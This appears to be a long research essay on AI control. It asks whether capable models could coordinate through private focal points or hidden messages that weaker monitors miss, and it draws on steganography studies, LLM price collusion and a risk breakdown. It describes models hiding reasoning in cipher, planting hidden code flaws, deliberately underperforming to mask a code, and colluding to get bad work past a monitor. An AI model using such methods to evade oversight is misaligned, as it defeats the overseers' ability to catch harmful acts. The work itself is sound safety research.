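Programs written by the two stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, performed almost as well with an unfamiliar partner as with a familiar one. Chirra and colleagues also found that programs by models from different families worked well together, so shared family can't fully explain the result. Memory of the games is an unlikely explanation too. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchen layouts in Overcooked V2, a cooking game the researchers also used, yet its programs beat every earlier method in that game.

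The results are less clear in the cooking game. In one kitchen, GPT-6 Astra's programs and GPT-5.6 Sol's programs both scored 214 points, but when paired with a new partner, Astra's score fell to 177 and Sol's only to 202.

The shared strategies also may not be focal points. Card and cooking games reward good play, and good players may converge because there are only a few good ways to play. The programs can also watch their partner and adjust during the game, which two models that each choose a single option can't do. I think the study shows that ability can bring separate models to compatible strategies when some strategies are better than others. The cat and dog game is closer to a pure focal-point problem because its two signalling conventions are equally good, and the evidence that ability helps in that game is much weaker.

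### A test that could settle the question

Three measurements on the same questions would separate these explanations:

1. how often two strong models match when they try to;
2. how often they agree when any answer will do;
3. how often a weaker model correctly predicts a strong model's choice.

Researchers would need to repeat the third measurement with several weaker models, ranging from slightly to much less capable. Some should come from the strong models' family and some from other developers. People and strong models from other families should make predictions too. Each player should see the options in a different order, so that players can't coordinate by picking the first one. Some questions should rule out the obvious options, so that players have a reason to look for subtle ones.

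The strong models' match rate is a natural standard for judging the predictions, because another copy of the strong model could predict a choice by making its own and would be right that often. If a weaker model does about as well, the strong models have no private focal point on those questions.

The numbers below are invented. In every row, two copies of a strong model make the same choice 80% of the time, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The last four columns show how often each observer correctly predicts the strong model's choice.

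| Why the strong models match | Agree when free to choose | People | Weak model, same family | Weak model, other family | Strong model, other family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The option is obvious to everyone | 50% | 78% | 78% | 77% | 79% |
| Common training data | 70% | 35% | 76% | 75% | 77% |
| Common family | 70% | 30% | 74% | 35% | 36% |
| Greater ability | 45% | 30% | 38% | 35% | 73% |

Only the last row supports the conjecture about capable models. In that case, the predictions should also get steadily worse as the gap in ability widens. A model one step weaker might be right 70% of the time, a model two steps weaker 55%, and a model three steps weaker 38%. If the predictions stayed near 75% at every step, ability would not be the explanation, however well the strong models matched.

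The free-choice column shows how often the models agree when they aren't trying to match. In the ability row, trying to match raises agreement from 45% to 80%, so the models are probably reasoning about each other. In the family row, it raises agreement only from 70% to 80%, so most of the agreement comes from shared habits rather than deliberate matching.

An average could hide the result that matters most. Suppose there are 100 questions, and a weak model is right 78% of the time on 90 of them but only 5% of the time on the other ten. Its average is

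0.9 × 78% + 0.1 × 5% = 70.7%.

A model that is right 71% of the time on every question would have nearly the same average, but only in the first case do the strong models have dependable focal points, ten of them, that the weak model almost never finds. Researchers would have to report results question by question, then check the worst ones with fresh runs and similar new questions, because a few will look bad by chance.

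Another useful check would be to run the prediction task twice, once with no background and once after showing the weak model some of the strong model's past choices. A real monitor would often have such a record. If a few examples let the weak model predict the strong model's other choices accurately, private focal points would be a smaller problem than the first run suggested.

No published study appears to have run this test. Ballestero and colleagues measured free agreement and deliberate matching, but did not ask a weaker model to predict a stronger one. Their prompts described the partner as another LLM, an identical copy or another person, but never as a weaker or stronger model. Aharon and colleagues included a guess task with an unnamed partner and ran it on Llama and Qwen models of very different sizes. They released the results, so anyone can already check how often the small models'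 guesses match the large models' choices. That would be an imperfect version of the test, with older models and only 28 questions, but it would be the first to check directly whether weaker models miss focal points that stronger ones find.

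## What does research on hidden messages say about weaker readers?

A weaker reader can miss a message's meaning because it doesn't know the code or because it can't follow the content. One measure separates these two causes, but it works only if the comparison reader is about as capable as the intended one. It is therefore poorly suited to finding a focal point that only more capable models notice, because an equally capable comparison reader would notice it too.

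Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one. The standard illustration comes from *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden checks all their letters and will stop any that seem to contain a secret. They have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent to the warden. The monitor in AI control has the same role as the warden.

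The warden may not even be able to tell that a hidden message exists. Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* summarises the earlier paper's finding that a system for checking who sent a message can also carry hidden content to a chosen receiver, though this weakens the check somewhat. Under reasonable conditions, detecting that content can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

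### A hidden message needs a shared reading

Choosing a code is a coordination game only for prisoners who didn't agree on one before their arrest, because they must each arrive at the same code separately.

Suppose one prisoner knows one of four secrets and can send one of four innocent messages. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the messages with the secrets, and each works perfectly if both prisoners use it. If each prisoner picks a pairing at random, they agree on average about one message in four, so the receiver identifies the secret 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had a similar problem with the light in the cat and dog game.

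A pairing that stands out can solve this. If each prisoner uses the special pairing with probability v, and otherwise picks one at random, the receiver identifies the secret with probability

¼ + ¾v².

This is 52% when v is 60%, and 86% when v is 90%.

Some pairings stand out to language models in advance. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, asked separate agents to match four values with four messages. For one set of messages, senders and receivers favoured the same pairing before they had interacted, and a new receiver identified every value correctly. When the sender had to use a conflicting pairing, a new receiver got every value wrong, which is worse than guessing. With another set, agents agreed when asked separately, but receivers still began the game well below perfect accuracy.

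### Information that a reader can use

In standard information theory, an encrypted letter can contain as much information about an escape plan as the same letter in plain words, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. That is little help to a warden who can't. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the reader:

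usable information = uncertainty without the message − uncertainty with the message.

A reader's uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any reader of its kind could achieve when assigning probabilities to the possible answers. The penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability assigned to the true answer.

Suppose the escape is equally likely to be tonight or tomorrow. Without the letter, every reader has 1 bit of uncertainty. A reader who can decrypt the letter has none left, and so gets 1 bit of usable information from it. A reader who can't make sense of it gets no usable information. A reader who can work out enough to be 90% sure, and is right 90% of the time, still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty and so gets 0.53 bits.

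If someone decrypts the letter for the second reader, its usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, even though decryption adds nothing to the letter's content. Claude Shannon's standard measure of information can't rise in this way. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates usable information as a version of Shannon's measure that depends on the observer. It also describes a score for single messages, which is negative when a reader would have done better to ignore the message.

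If a strong reader can do everything a weak one can, it is never more uncertain about the answer than the weak one, with or without the message. But the message may reduce the strong reader's uncertainty by less, because it may have been able to work out most of the answer already.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, used this idea to measure hidden content. Older methods look for statistical differences between a suspicious text and innocent ones. For a language model's reasoning, nobody has a reliable sample of innocent text, since deciding which reasoning is innocent is the whole problem. Anwar and colleagues instead compare what two readers can do with the same message, usually by measuring accuracy on a task:

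steganographic gap = the receiver's gain from the message − the comparison reader's gain.

The receiver can read any hidden content, but the comparison reader doesn't know the code. The table shows an invented example with two possible comparison readers.

| Reader | Accuracy without the message | Accuracy with the message | Gain | Steganographic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 40% | 80% | 40 points | |
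| Equally able reader without the code | 40% | 75% | 35 points | 5 points |
| Weaker reader without the code | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 30 points |

Dividing each gap by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, which is 0.125 for the equally able reader and 0.75 for the weaker one.

Both comparisons use the same message. An equally able reader gets 35 of the 40 points without knowing the code, so knowing the code accounts for only about 5. The weaker reader misses another 25 points that the equally able reader gets without the code. The simplest explanation is that the reasoning was too hard for the weaker reader.

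Anwar and colleagues prove that a gap between able and weak readers can appear even when nobody has hidden anything. In their example, the right answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the message is that number plus noise drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An able reader answers 1 whenever the message is above ½ and is right about 69% of the time. A weak reader that always answers 1 is right 50% of the time. Neither could beat 50% without the message, so only the able reader benefits from it, and the gap is about 19 points.

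For this reason, they specify a comparison reader similar in ability to the receiver, one that would do as well on the openly readable part of a message. With a weaker reader, the measure can't distinguish a hidden code from reasoning that is too hard for that reader to follow. They suggest repeating the measurement with several readers of different ability, since a gap that persists with capable readers is stronger evidence of a code.

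### Weaker readers in experiments

Models still had only a limited ability to hide their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues simulated it. In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions using reasoning it had written earlier. A comparison reader got the same reasoning with some words in cipher. This reader was either the same model, for the equally able case, or a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, for the weaker case. The table gives the steganographic gap in percentage points for school maths problems and for puzzles about a sequence of coin flips.

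| Share of words in cipher | Maths, equally able reader | Maths, weaker reader | Coin flips, equally able reader | Coin flips, weaker reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −19.1 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 5.2 | −2.5 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 23.9 | 24.6 | 9.7 | 17.5 |
| All | 59.2 | 58.9 | 48.3 | 40.1 |

On the maths problems, plain reasoning raised the weaker reader's accuracy from 15% to 93% and the receiver's from 32% to 91%. The weaker reader could follow the reasoning well, and gained more because it had started lower. With a quarter of the words in cipher, the gap was already positive for the equally able reader but still negative for the weaker one, so an auditor who had only the weaker reader would have missed the cipher.

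On the coin puzzles, both readers started near 50%, and the weaker reader usually had the larger gap. Comparison with a weaker reader can therefore miss a real code as well as suggest one that isn't there.

Another experiment varied how much of the code a model knew while keeping its size constant. Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of the 3-billion-parameter model that used zero, two or four private words. When the receiver used four, a reader that knew none of them missed 92% of the gain, and a reader that knew two missed 29%. When the receiver used two, a reader that knew neither missed 70%. The readers that missed 29% and 70% each lacked two words, but the first did much better, probably because it knew some of the code and could work out the rest.

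The third experiment used stronger models. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher while it planted a hidden flaw in a computer program. Each reader had to recover the secret input that would trigger the flaw. The table shows the results after 5,000 training examples. At that point, the trained model itself recovered the input 87% of the time.

| Comparison reader | Secret inputs recovered | Steganographic gap |
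|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 9 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 71% | 18 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 48 points |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 56 points |

GPT-5 did not have the smallest gap, although it is newer and more capable than GPT-4.1, so ability alone doesn't explain the results. The GPT-5 models often returned an empty reply when shown the cipher. Anwar and colleagues suspect that safety training discouraged them from working with obscured text, so their larger gaps partly reflect refusal. They also suggest that models from the writer's own family may share tendencies that help them decode its messages. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from that family, did better than either GPT-5 model.

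The paper reports that the gap grew with further training, but this depends partly on how the gap is scaled. Between 5,000 and 6,000 examples, GPT-5's normalised gap rose from 0.65 to 1.00, while its gap in percentage points fell from 56.3 to 23.5. The trained model's accuracy at reading its own messages had fallen from 87% to 23.5%. At 6,000 examples, GPT-5 missed all of the trained model's gain, but that gain was much smaller than before.

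Weak readers can also improve with help. On the coin puzzles, the gap shrank for the 14-billion- and 3-billion-parameter readers when they had to reason about the text for longer. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite private words in plain language. With its help, the gain of a reader that didn't know the words rose from 3.5 points to 48.0, close to the receiver's 51.1.

### When able readers can find the code themselves

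The steganographic gap assumes that the comparison reader lacks the code. But if the code is a focal point, a capable reader may find it without being told.

Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a style that revealed the right decision. The original model, without that training, predicted the decision from the summaries with about 88% accuracy, the same as the trained model, and gained more from reading them. They don't count the style as steganography, because any capable model could read it. In earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues, a model also began with an openly readable style, but moved to a private code after much more training.

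A style that any capable model can read might still be lost on a weak one. In the example with four messages, suppose that the sender and receiver each use the special pairing 90% of the time. The receiver identifies the secret 86% of the time, and so does an equally able reader, which makes the gap zero. A weaker reader that uses the special pairing only half the time identifies the secret with probability

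¼ + ¾ × 0.9 × 0.5 = 59%.

Its gap is 27 points. Reasoning that is merely too hard produces much the same pattern, with a large gap for a weaker reader and little or no gap for an equally able one.

Researchers could tell the two apart by explaining the special pairing to the weaker reader. In the example, the reader's accuracy would rise from 59% to about 93%, since it would go wrong only when the sender used some other pairing. If the reasoning were too hard for the reader, the explanation would help much less. The rewriting experiment comes close to this test, but it used private words that a model had learned in training, rather than a code that capable models would find on their own.

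### What the measure misses

If two models settle on a focal point without communicating, auditors have no message to give a comparison reader. They would have to test how well a weaker model predicts the two models' choice instead.

Even when there is a message, how much an auditor finds depends on the task they set. In another test, Anwar and colleagues put all the words of some maths reasoning in cipher but left the digits readable. When readers had to give the answer to the problem, the gap was only 0.7 points, so an auditor who set only that task would have found almost nothing hidden. The gap was 44.8 points when readers had to say whether the reasoning mentioned being tested.

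Adding tasks helps but can't solve this completely. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message would show no gap on any listed task but a positive gap on another task. Each new task can only reduce the number of messages that go undetected. The measure also misses content that becomes useful after the test ends, or only in combination with information that the auditor left out.

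The measure is designed to exclude hidden content that is irrelevant to the task, such as a watermark that identifies which company's model wrote a text. It depends on how useful the hidden content is, not how much there is, so a single hidden bit can produce a large gap if a decision depends on it.

A receiver could also hide its advantage by doing badly on purpose. In the invented example, scoring 75% instead of 80% would close its gap with the equally able reader. But the receiver would have to know roughly how well the comparison reader does, and auditors can make this harder by keeping that reader's identity secret or using several readers.

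The measured gap between readers can also be too large, when the comparison reader performs below its ability. In one test, a comparison reader judged loan applications correctly only 48% of the time because the summaries looked unlike those it had learned from. After it rewrote the summaries in its own style, it was right 65% of the time.

### How good are models at hiding information?

By 2025, researchers had shown that language models could pass hidden messages when instructed or trained to. In a 2024 study by Mathew and colleagues, the behaviour also emerged when models trained against an overseer. Hidden reasoning, in which a model works through a problem inside text that seems to be about something else, was far more limited. In the best result from Zolkowski and colleagues in 2025, a model tracked one yes-or-no value through a few updates.

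The difference between learning to hide messages and learning to hide reasoning was still large in 2026. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) tried three ways of teaching each skill: examples in the prompt, training by reward, and training on finished examples. Models learned to hide messages by all three methods. On most tasks, they learned hidden reasoning only from finished examples, and where they succeeded, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as hiding messages. With training by reward, one model encoded hidden messages almost perfectly after about 100 steps, but reached only 69% accuracy on hidden reasoning after 760 steps, where guessing would give 50%.

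The exception was a cover task that made information especially easy to hide. On that task, GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to manage hidden reasoning when given instructions and examples in the prompt. It answered 92% of the hidden problems correctly, compared with 46% when it couldn't write out any working.

When the researchers supplied a code for the same cover task and rewarded only the final answer, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters reached 100% accuracy within 30 steps, while one with 35 billion stayed at chance. This is evidence that a larger model can learn to use a code that a smaller one can't, but not that two large models would invent the same code.

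Nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model. That offers limited reassurance about collusion, because two models that only have to agree on which piece of bad work to approve need a short message at most, not a long hidden calculation.

Such models may need to share experience as well as ability. Dineen and colleagues found that some pairs of agents, but not others, developed covert understandings through repeated interaction.

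## Does tacit collusion between AI agents depend on focal points or on capability?

Tacit collusion between AI sellers depends mostly on repeated play, in which each seller sees what the others did and can respond. Focal points help determine which price the sellers settle on. Sellers need some basic competence, but beyond that, experiments have not shown that collusion rises steadily with capability. Two models that must make the same choice on the first attempt get no feedback beforehand, so much of the evidence from markets doesn't apply to them.

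### How the threat of a price war keeps prices high

Economists have long studied how sellers can keep prices high without an agreement. All the sellers would earn more at a high price, but each could earn still more by undercutting the rest. Undercutting has no later consequences if they compete only once, but when they compete repeatedly, a seller that undercuts today has to expect its rivals to cut their prices tomorrow.

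*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers, each of which pays 1.00 to produce a unit. The competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone, is 1.33 and earns each seller 0.08 per round. The monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' combined profit, is 2.05 and earns each seller 0.20 per round. If the other three charge 2.05, a seller earns the most by charging about 1.60, which brings it 0.355 in that round.

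Suppose the sellers all charge 2.05 until somebody undercuts, and then charge the competitive price forever. Economists call this a grim trigger strategy. Let δ be the value that a seller places now on one unit of profit in the next round. Undercutting doesn't pay if

0.20 / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.355 + 0.08δ / (1 − δ),

which is the same as

δ ≥ (0.355 − 0.20) / (0.355 − 0.08) = 0.56.

The table repeats this calculation for lower prices.

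| Price that all four charge | Profit per seller each round | Undercutting doesn't pay if δ is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.12 | 17% |
| 1.70 | 0.16 | 33% |
| 1.90 | 0.19 | 46% |
| 2.05 | 0.20 | 56% |

Sellers with a δ of 60% could sustain any of these prices or any price in between. The threat therefore explains how a high price can last, but not how sellers settle on a particular price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about repeated-game theory in general. If the sellers knew the demand formula, they could all work out that 2.05 is best. Real sellers seldom know it, so they face a coordination game, which a focal point can help them solve.

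### Focal prices in real markets

A law meant to keep prices down can provide a focal point for tacit collusion. During the 1980s, most American credit-card issuers faced a state limit on the interest rate they could charge. In *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, Knittel and Stango (2003) tested whether issuers used these limits to coordinate.

However, an issuer may charge the maximum only because the law stops it from charging more. Suppose the limit is 18%. If issuers would otherwise charge 21%, the law explains why they all charge 18%. But if competition would otherwise bring the rate down to 15%, issuers who all charge 18% may be using the limit as a focal point. Knittel and Stango used a statistical model to tell these cases apart. They found that tacit collusion at limits above the competitive rate was common in the early 1980s, and that it became harder to sustain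 as the market became national later in the decade.

An earlier working paper from the same project, *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion*, reports that well over half of the issuers in its sample charged exactly the maximum rate. Collusion was less likely where the maximum was higher, which fits the table above, since a higher shared price makes undercutting more tempting. It was more likely where fewer issuers dominated the market. A focal point seems to have helped issuers choose a rate, but they still needed a reason to stick to it.

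American petrol stations provide weaker evidence. *Odd Prices at Retail Gasoline Stations* (Lewis, 2015) found that prices were higher and changed less often in places where more prices ended in odd digits, particularly 5 or 9. Stations that consider only a few endings have fewer prices to coordinate on. Lewis controlled for other features of the market, but this is still a correlation, and something else about those places could explain both patterns.

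### Simple programs can learn to collude

Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that sellers don't need to understand a market to collude in it. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation, defined here by the previous round's prices. After each round, the program updates the score of the price it chose, using the profit it earned and the best score available in the new situation. At first it tries many prices at random, then it gradually favors those with high scores.

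Two such programs, with no way to communicate, learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to punish price cuts. When one lowered its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Learning this took a great deal of practice. Researchers who use the method often treat learning as finished only when the price a program would choose in each situation has stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

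These programs have no information about round numbers, legal limits or what other sellers usually do, so they can't have found a focal point by reasoning about what stands out to a partner. They had feedback and time to learn from it, but they are far less capable than any language model.

Researchers disagree about how general the result is. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) showed that programs can appear to collude because they stopped trying other prices too early. Bichler and colleagues tested seven learning methods in a more competitive market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most pairs ended near the competitive price, although some needed millions of rounds.

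The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins rose in local markets with two competitors after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. One would expect this if the programs had learned to respond to each other, but it doesn't show whether a focal price played any part.

### Language models as sellers

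Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 competed for 300 rounds as the only sellers in a version of the same market. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. Each copy saw the prices from the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating or avoiding price wars.

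Fish and colleagues used two versions of the instructions, and prices ended above the competitive level with both. One version added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and the average price was 1.69. The other repeated that profit was the main goal. Prices were higher with that version, sometimes above the monopoly price, and combined profits came close to the maximum.

The copies tended to answer a low price with several rounds of low prices, as a threat of retaliation requires. Their notes also expressed worry about price wars. To check whether this worry affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced a copy's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. It set a substantially higher price. GPT-4 had presumably learned in training that price wars are bad, so the two copies began with some of the understanding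 that Q-learning programs acquire by trial and error.

Lee's experiment shows the role of focal prices more clearly. It used the cheapest current model from each of four developers, with reasoning set to its minimum, and ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each combination of models. The collusion index measures the result:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

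An index of 0 means sellers earn as much as they would at the competitive price, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopoly would. When all four sellers in a market were the same model, the index averaged 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.24 for DeepSeek's Flash model and −0.15 for GPT-5 Nano.

In every run, every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50. In most markets with only Gemini sellers, the price then fell and settled at a profitable level, but in 4 of the 20 it stayed at 3.00. That was so far above the monopoly price that each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The sellers in those 4 markets had coordinated on a focal point that was bad for them, though they described it as a stable cooperative outcome.

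The opening price also mattered in mixed markets. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached an index of 0.92, the highest of any combination. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached 0.73, far above the 0.24 for DeepSeek alone. But a market with one seller of each model averaged only 0.02. According to Lee, Gemini's high opening price acts as an anchor, as long as the other sellers stop adjusting before they drive the price down.

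### Does collusion rise with capability?

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026), which studied markets where every seller was the same model, reports the largest differences between weaker and stronger models. The table gives the average collusion index.

| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
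| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | Not tested |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

The three commercial models at the top are much more capable than the small open ones and colluded more, but collusion did not rise steadily with capability among the open models. With two sellers, the largest Qwen model colluded less than both smaller ones, and Mistral 7B colluded more than all three.

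The negative scores also need a different explanation, because sellers that earn less than the competitive profit are pricing badly, whatever they intend towards each other. The index is based on profit, so it rises when a model gets better at finding profitable prices as well as when it gets better at colluding. Models have improved at finding profitable prices. In *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests by Fish, Gonczarowski, Shorrer and others, scores for setting prices without a competitor rose by 17 to 18 points out of 100 for each year later that a model was released.

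A fairer comparison would use only models that can find the monopoly price, which is the most profitable price for a sole seller. Fish and colleagues checked this before their main experiment. Of five models from 2023, only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, in all three of its runs. A test of collusion is therefore not very informative for models below a certain level of ability.

Above that level of capability, the evidence doesn't show a clear rise in collusion. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the two-seller experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had brought GPT-4 close to monopoly profits. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2 is much more capable than GPT-4, but it colluded less successfully than GPT-4 had two years earlier. They also changed how the sellers stored their notes,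 so the model may not be the only reason for the difference.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, paired models of different sizes. Two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. When a 14-billion-parameter model replaced one copy, prices were still 21% above that level, but took an average of 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. In the one run the paper describes in detail, the larger model held its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried various prices and eventually followed. A weaker model could therefore collude with a stronger one, given enough time to observe the stronger one's prices. The main results don't include a pair of 14-billion-parameter models, so they can't show whether two weaker models would have colluded less.

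Other changes had much larger effects than model size. When one of two equally able sellers couldn't see the other's past prices, the rise above the competitive level fell from 22% to 7%. When a language model faced a trained Q-learning program, the two never settled on a high price within 1,000 rounds. Bichler and colleagues found that the way a company sets up its sellers can decide the outcome. Language models that saw the full price history and chose a price every round kept prices high, while models that saw only a summary and set a range of prices to draw from for the next 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price.

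These results suggest that feedback explains collusion better than capability does. Sellers collude when they can see each other's moves clearly and respond quickly, and they collude less when either becomes harder.

### How groups of models settle on a convention

To collude, sellers have to find a common price and also resist undercutting it. Players of the naming game only have to find a common word. Two randomly chosen members of a group each name a word, and both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. They then play with other partners, remembering their recent rounds. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) found that groups of language models playing this game came to agree on a single word, although no member ever saw the whole group. A group could also consistently favour one word even when its members, asked individually, had no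 preference.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how this depends on the size of the group. They used four models and eleven pairs of words, chosen because they tend to bring out bias. Players gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and each remembered its last five meetings. With two words, there are only 1,365 possible memories, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for each memory. They could then simulate very large groups without running the model again.

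For copies of GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the chance that the group settled on "African" depended strongly on its size.

| Copies in the group | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group. As the group grows, luck averages out, and even a slight tendency in how the model responds to its memories determines the outcome almost every time. The group size at which this happened ranged from 2 copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

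Groups did not always settle on the word their members preferred at first. A single copy of Llama 3.1 favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". All four models had nearly the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi-4 settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". Developers who test only one copy could therefore mispredict what a group will do after its members interact. They could predict this better by simulating the group, as Flint and colleagues did, because the outcome in a large enough group is almost certain.

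Price collusion, by contrast, weakens as the group grows. Keppo and colleagues found that three sellers raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by only 3%. Each additional seller is another one that might undercut the rest. In the naming game nobody gains by departing from the common word, so a larger group doesn't make the convention less stable. AI models that wanted to get bad work past a monitor would probably be in a situation closer to the naming game, since they would share an aim. The difficulty that large groups of sellers have in colluding is therefore little reason to expect that large groups of such models would fail to coordinate.

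### What changes when there is only one attempt

Feedback can replace both a focal point and most of the ability needed to find one. As in Crawford and Haller's work on repeated play, players who see each other's earlier choices can use them to tell otherwise identical options apart. With ten such options, two players match 10% of the time at the first attempt. If they fail and then pick at random between the two options they just named, they match half the time on every later attempt. Within five attempts, their chance of matching is

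1 − 0.9 × 0.5⁴ = 94%.

Both players have to follow the same simple rule, but neither has to notice anything special about the options. Players who get only one attempt stay at 10% unless something stands out to both of them.

How developers run supervised AI models determines whether the models get more than one attempt at coordinating. A model that starts each task with no memory, and never learns which of its earlier work the monitor flagged, is always making a first attempt. Shared notes, logs of the monitor's decisions or further training on the results could turn separate tasks into a repeated game. The market experiments suggest that limiting this feedback would make coordination harder, even for capable models.

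Failure also has worse consequences under supervision. A seller that guesses wrong loses one round's profit and tries again, but a model whose sabotage reaches a human reviewer may not get another chance. If each failed match in the example had a 50% chance of ending the game, the players' chance of matching within five attempts would fall from 94% to 40%. If every failure ended the game, it would fall to 10%, their chance on the first attempt.

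The threat of retaliation carries over even less. It stops sellers from making short-term gains at each other's expense, but two models with the same aim have no such gains to make.

The opening prices in Lee's experiment are the market evidence closest to a first attempt, because each seller set its price before seeing any other. Two Gemini sellers always opened at the same price, and so did two Claude sellers, but a Gemini seller and a Claude seller never did. The opening prices of GPT and DeepSeek sellers varied widely. The models weren't trying to match, and all four were cheap models using little or no reasoning, so these matches came from the habits of particular models rather than from greater capability. Scores on one-shot tests that do require coordination show no clear order by capability either. On the coordination scenarios in *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026),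 GPT-5 Nano scored 0.85 and the much stronger GPT-5.2 scored 0.81, although that test rewards choosing the action with the best total payoff, which is easier than finding a focal point among equally good options.

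## How much does a weaker monitor lose by missing the focal point?

A weaker monitor loses little by missing a focal point if it can recognise the harmful act that follows, but a great deal if the act looks innocent. The loss also depends on whether overseers can rerun the models to see what they choose, and on how much of the models' reasoning overseers can read. Nobody has measured the loss directly.

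### Five conditions for harm

A private focal point leads to harm only if all of the following hold:

1. The models share a harmful aim.
2. Each recognises a situation in which it could act on that aim.
3. They converge on the same option.
4. The joint act works.
5. The monitor misses the act itself, as well as the signal that prompted it.

Giving each condition a probability and multiplying them can mislead. As an example with invented numbers, suppose developers think a new model is equally likely to be of a less capable or a more capable kind.

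| Condition | Less capable | More capable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harmful aim | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Each recognises the situation | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| They converge | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| The act works | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| The monitor misses it | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| All five | 0.002% | 2.5% | 1.3% |

Multiplying the five averages gives

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3%,

but the correct figure is 1.3%, about four times as high. The averages hide the fact that the abilities come together. If a model can recognise the situation, it is probably the more capable kind, which is also better at the rest.

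There is some reason to expect abilities to cluster like this. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models a system's skill at a task as a function of its general ability. The skill stays flat until general ability reaches a minimum level, then rises in a straight line, then levels off. Skills with similar minimum levels would start to improve at about the same time.

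Multiplying can also overstate the risk. If the models do 100 tasks and each carries an independent 0.3% risk, the total comes to 26%. But the models have a harmful aim in only 10% of cases, so the true risk can't be above 10%.

The last two conditions may also work against each other, because drastic acts are easier to notice. Suppose half the available acts are drastic, and these work 80% of the time and escape the monitor 10% of the time. The other half are subtle, work 20% of the time and escape 90% of the time. Overall, 13% of acts will both work and escape, compared with the 25% we would get by multiplying the two averages, which are both 50%.

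More capable models may also be less likely to have harmful aims. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. In the table, halving the more capable model's chance of a harmful aim would reduce its total to about 1.3%, still hundreds of times the less capable model's.

### How a tiny signal can do a lot of harm

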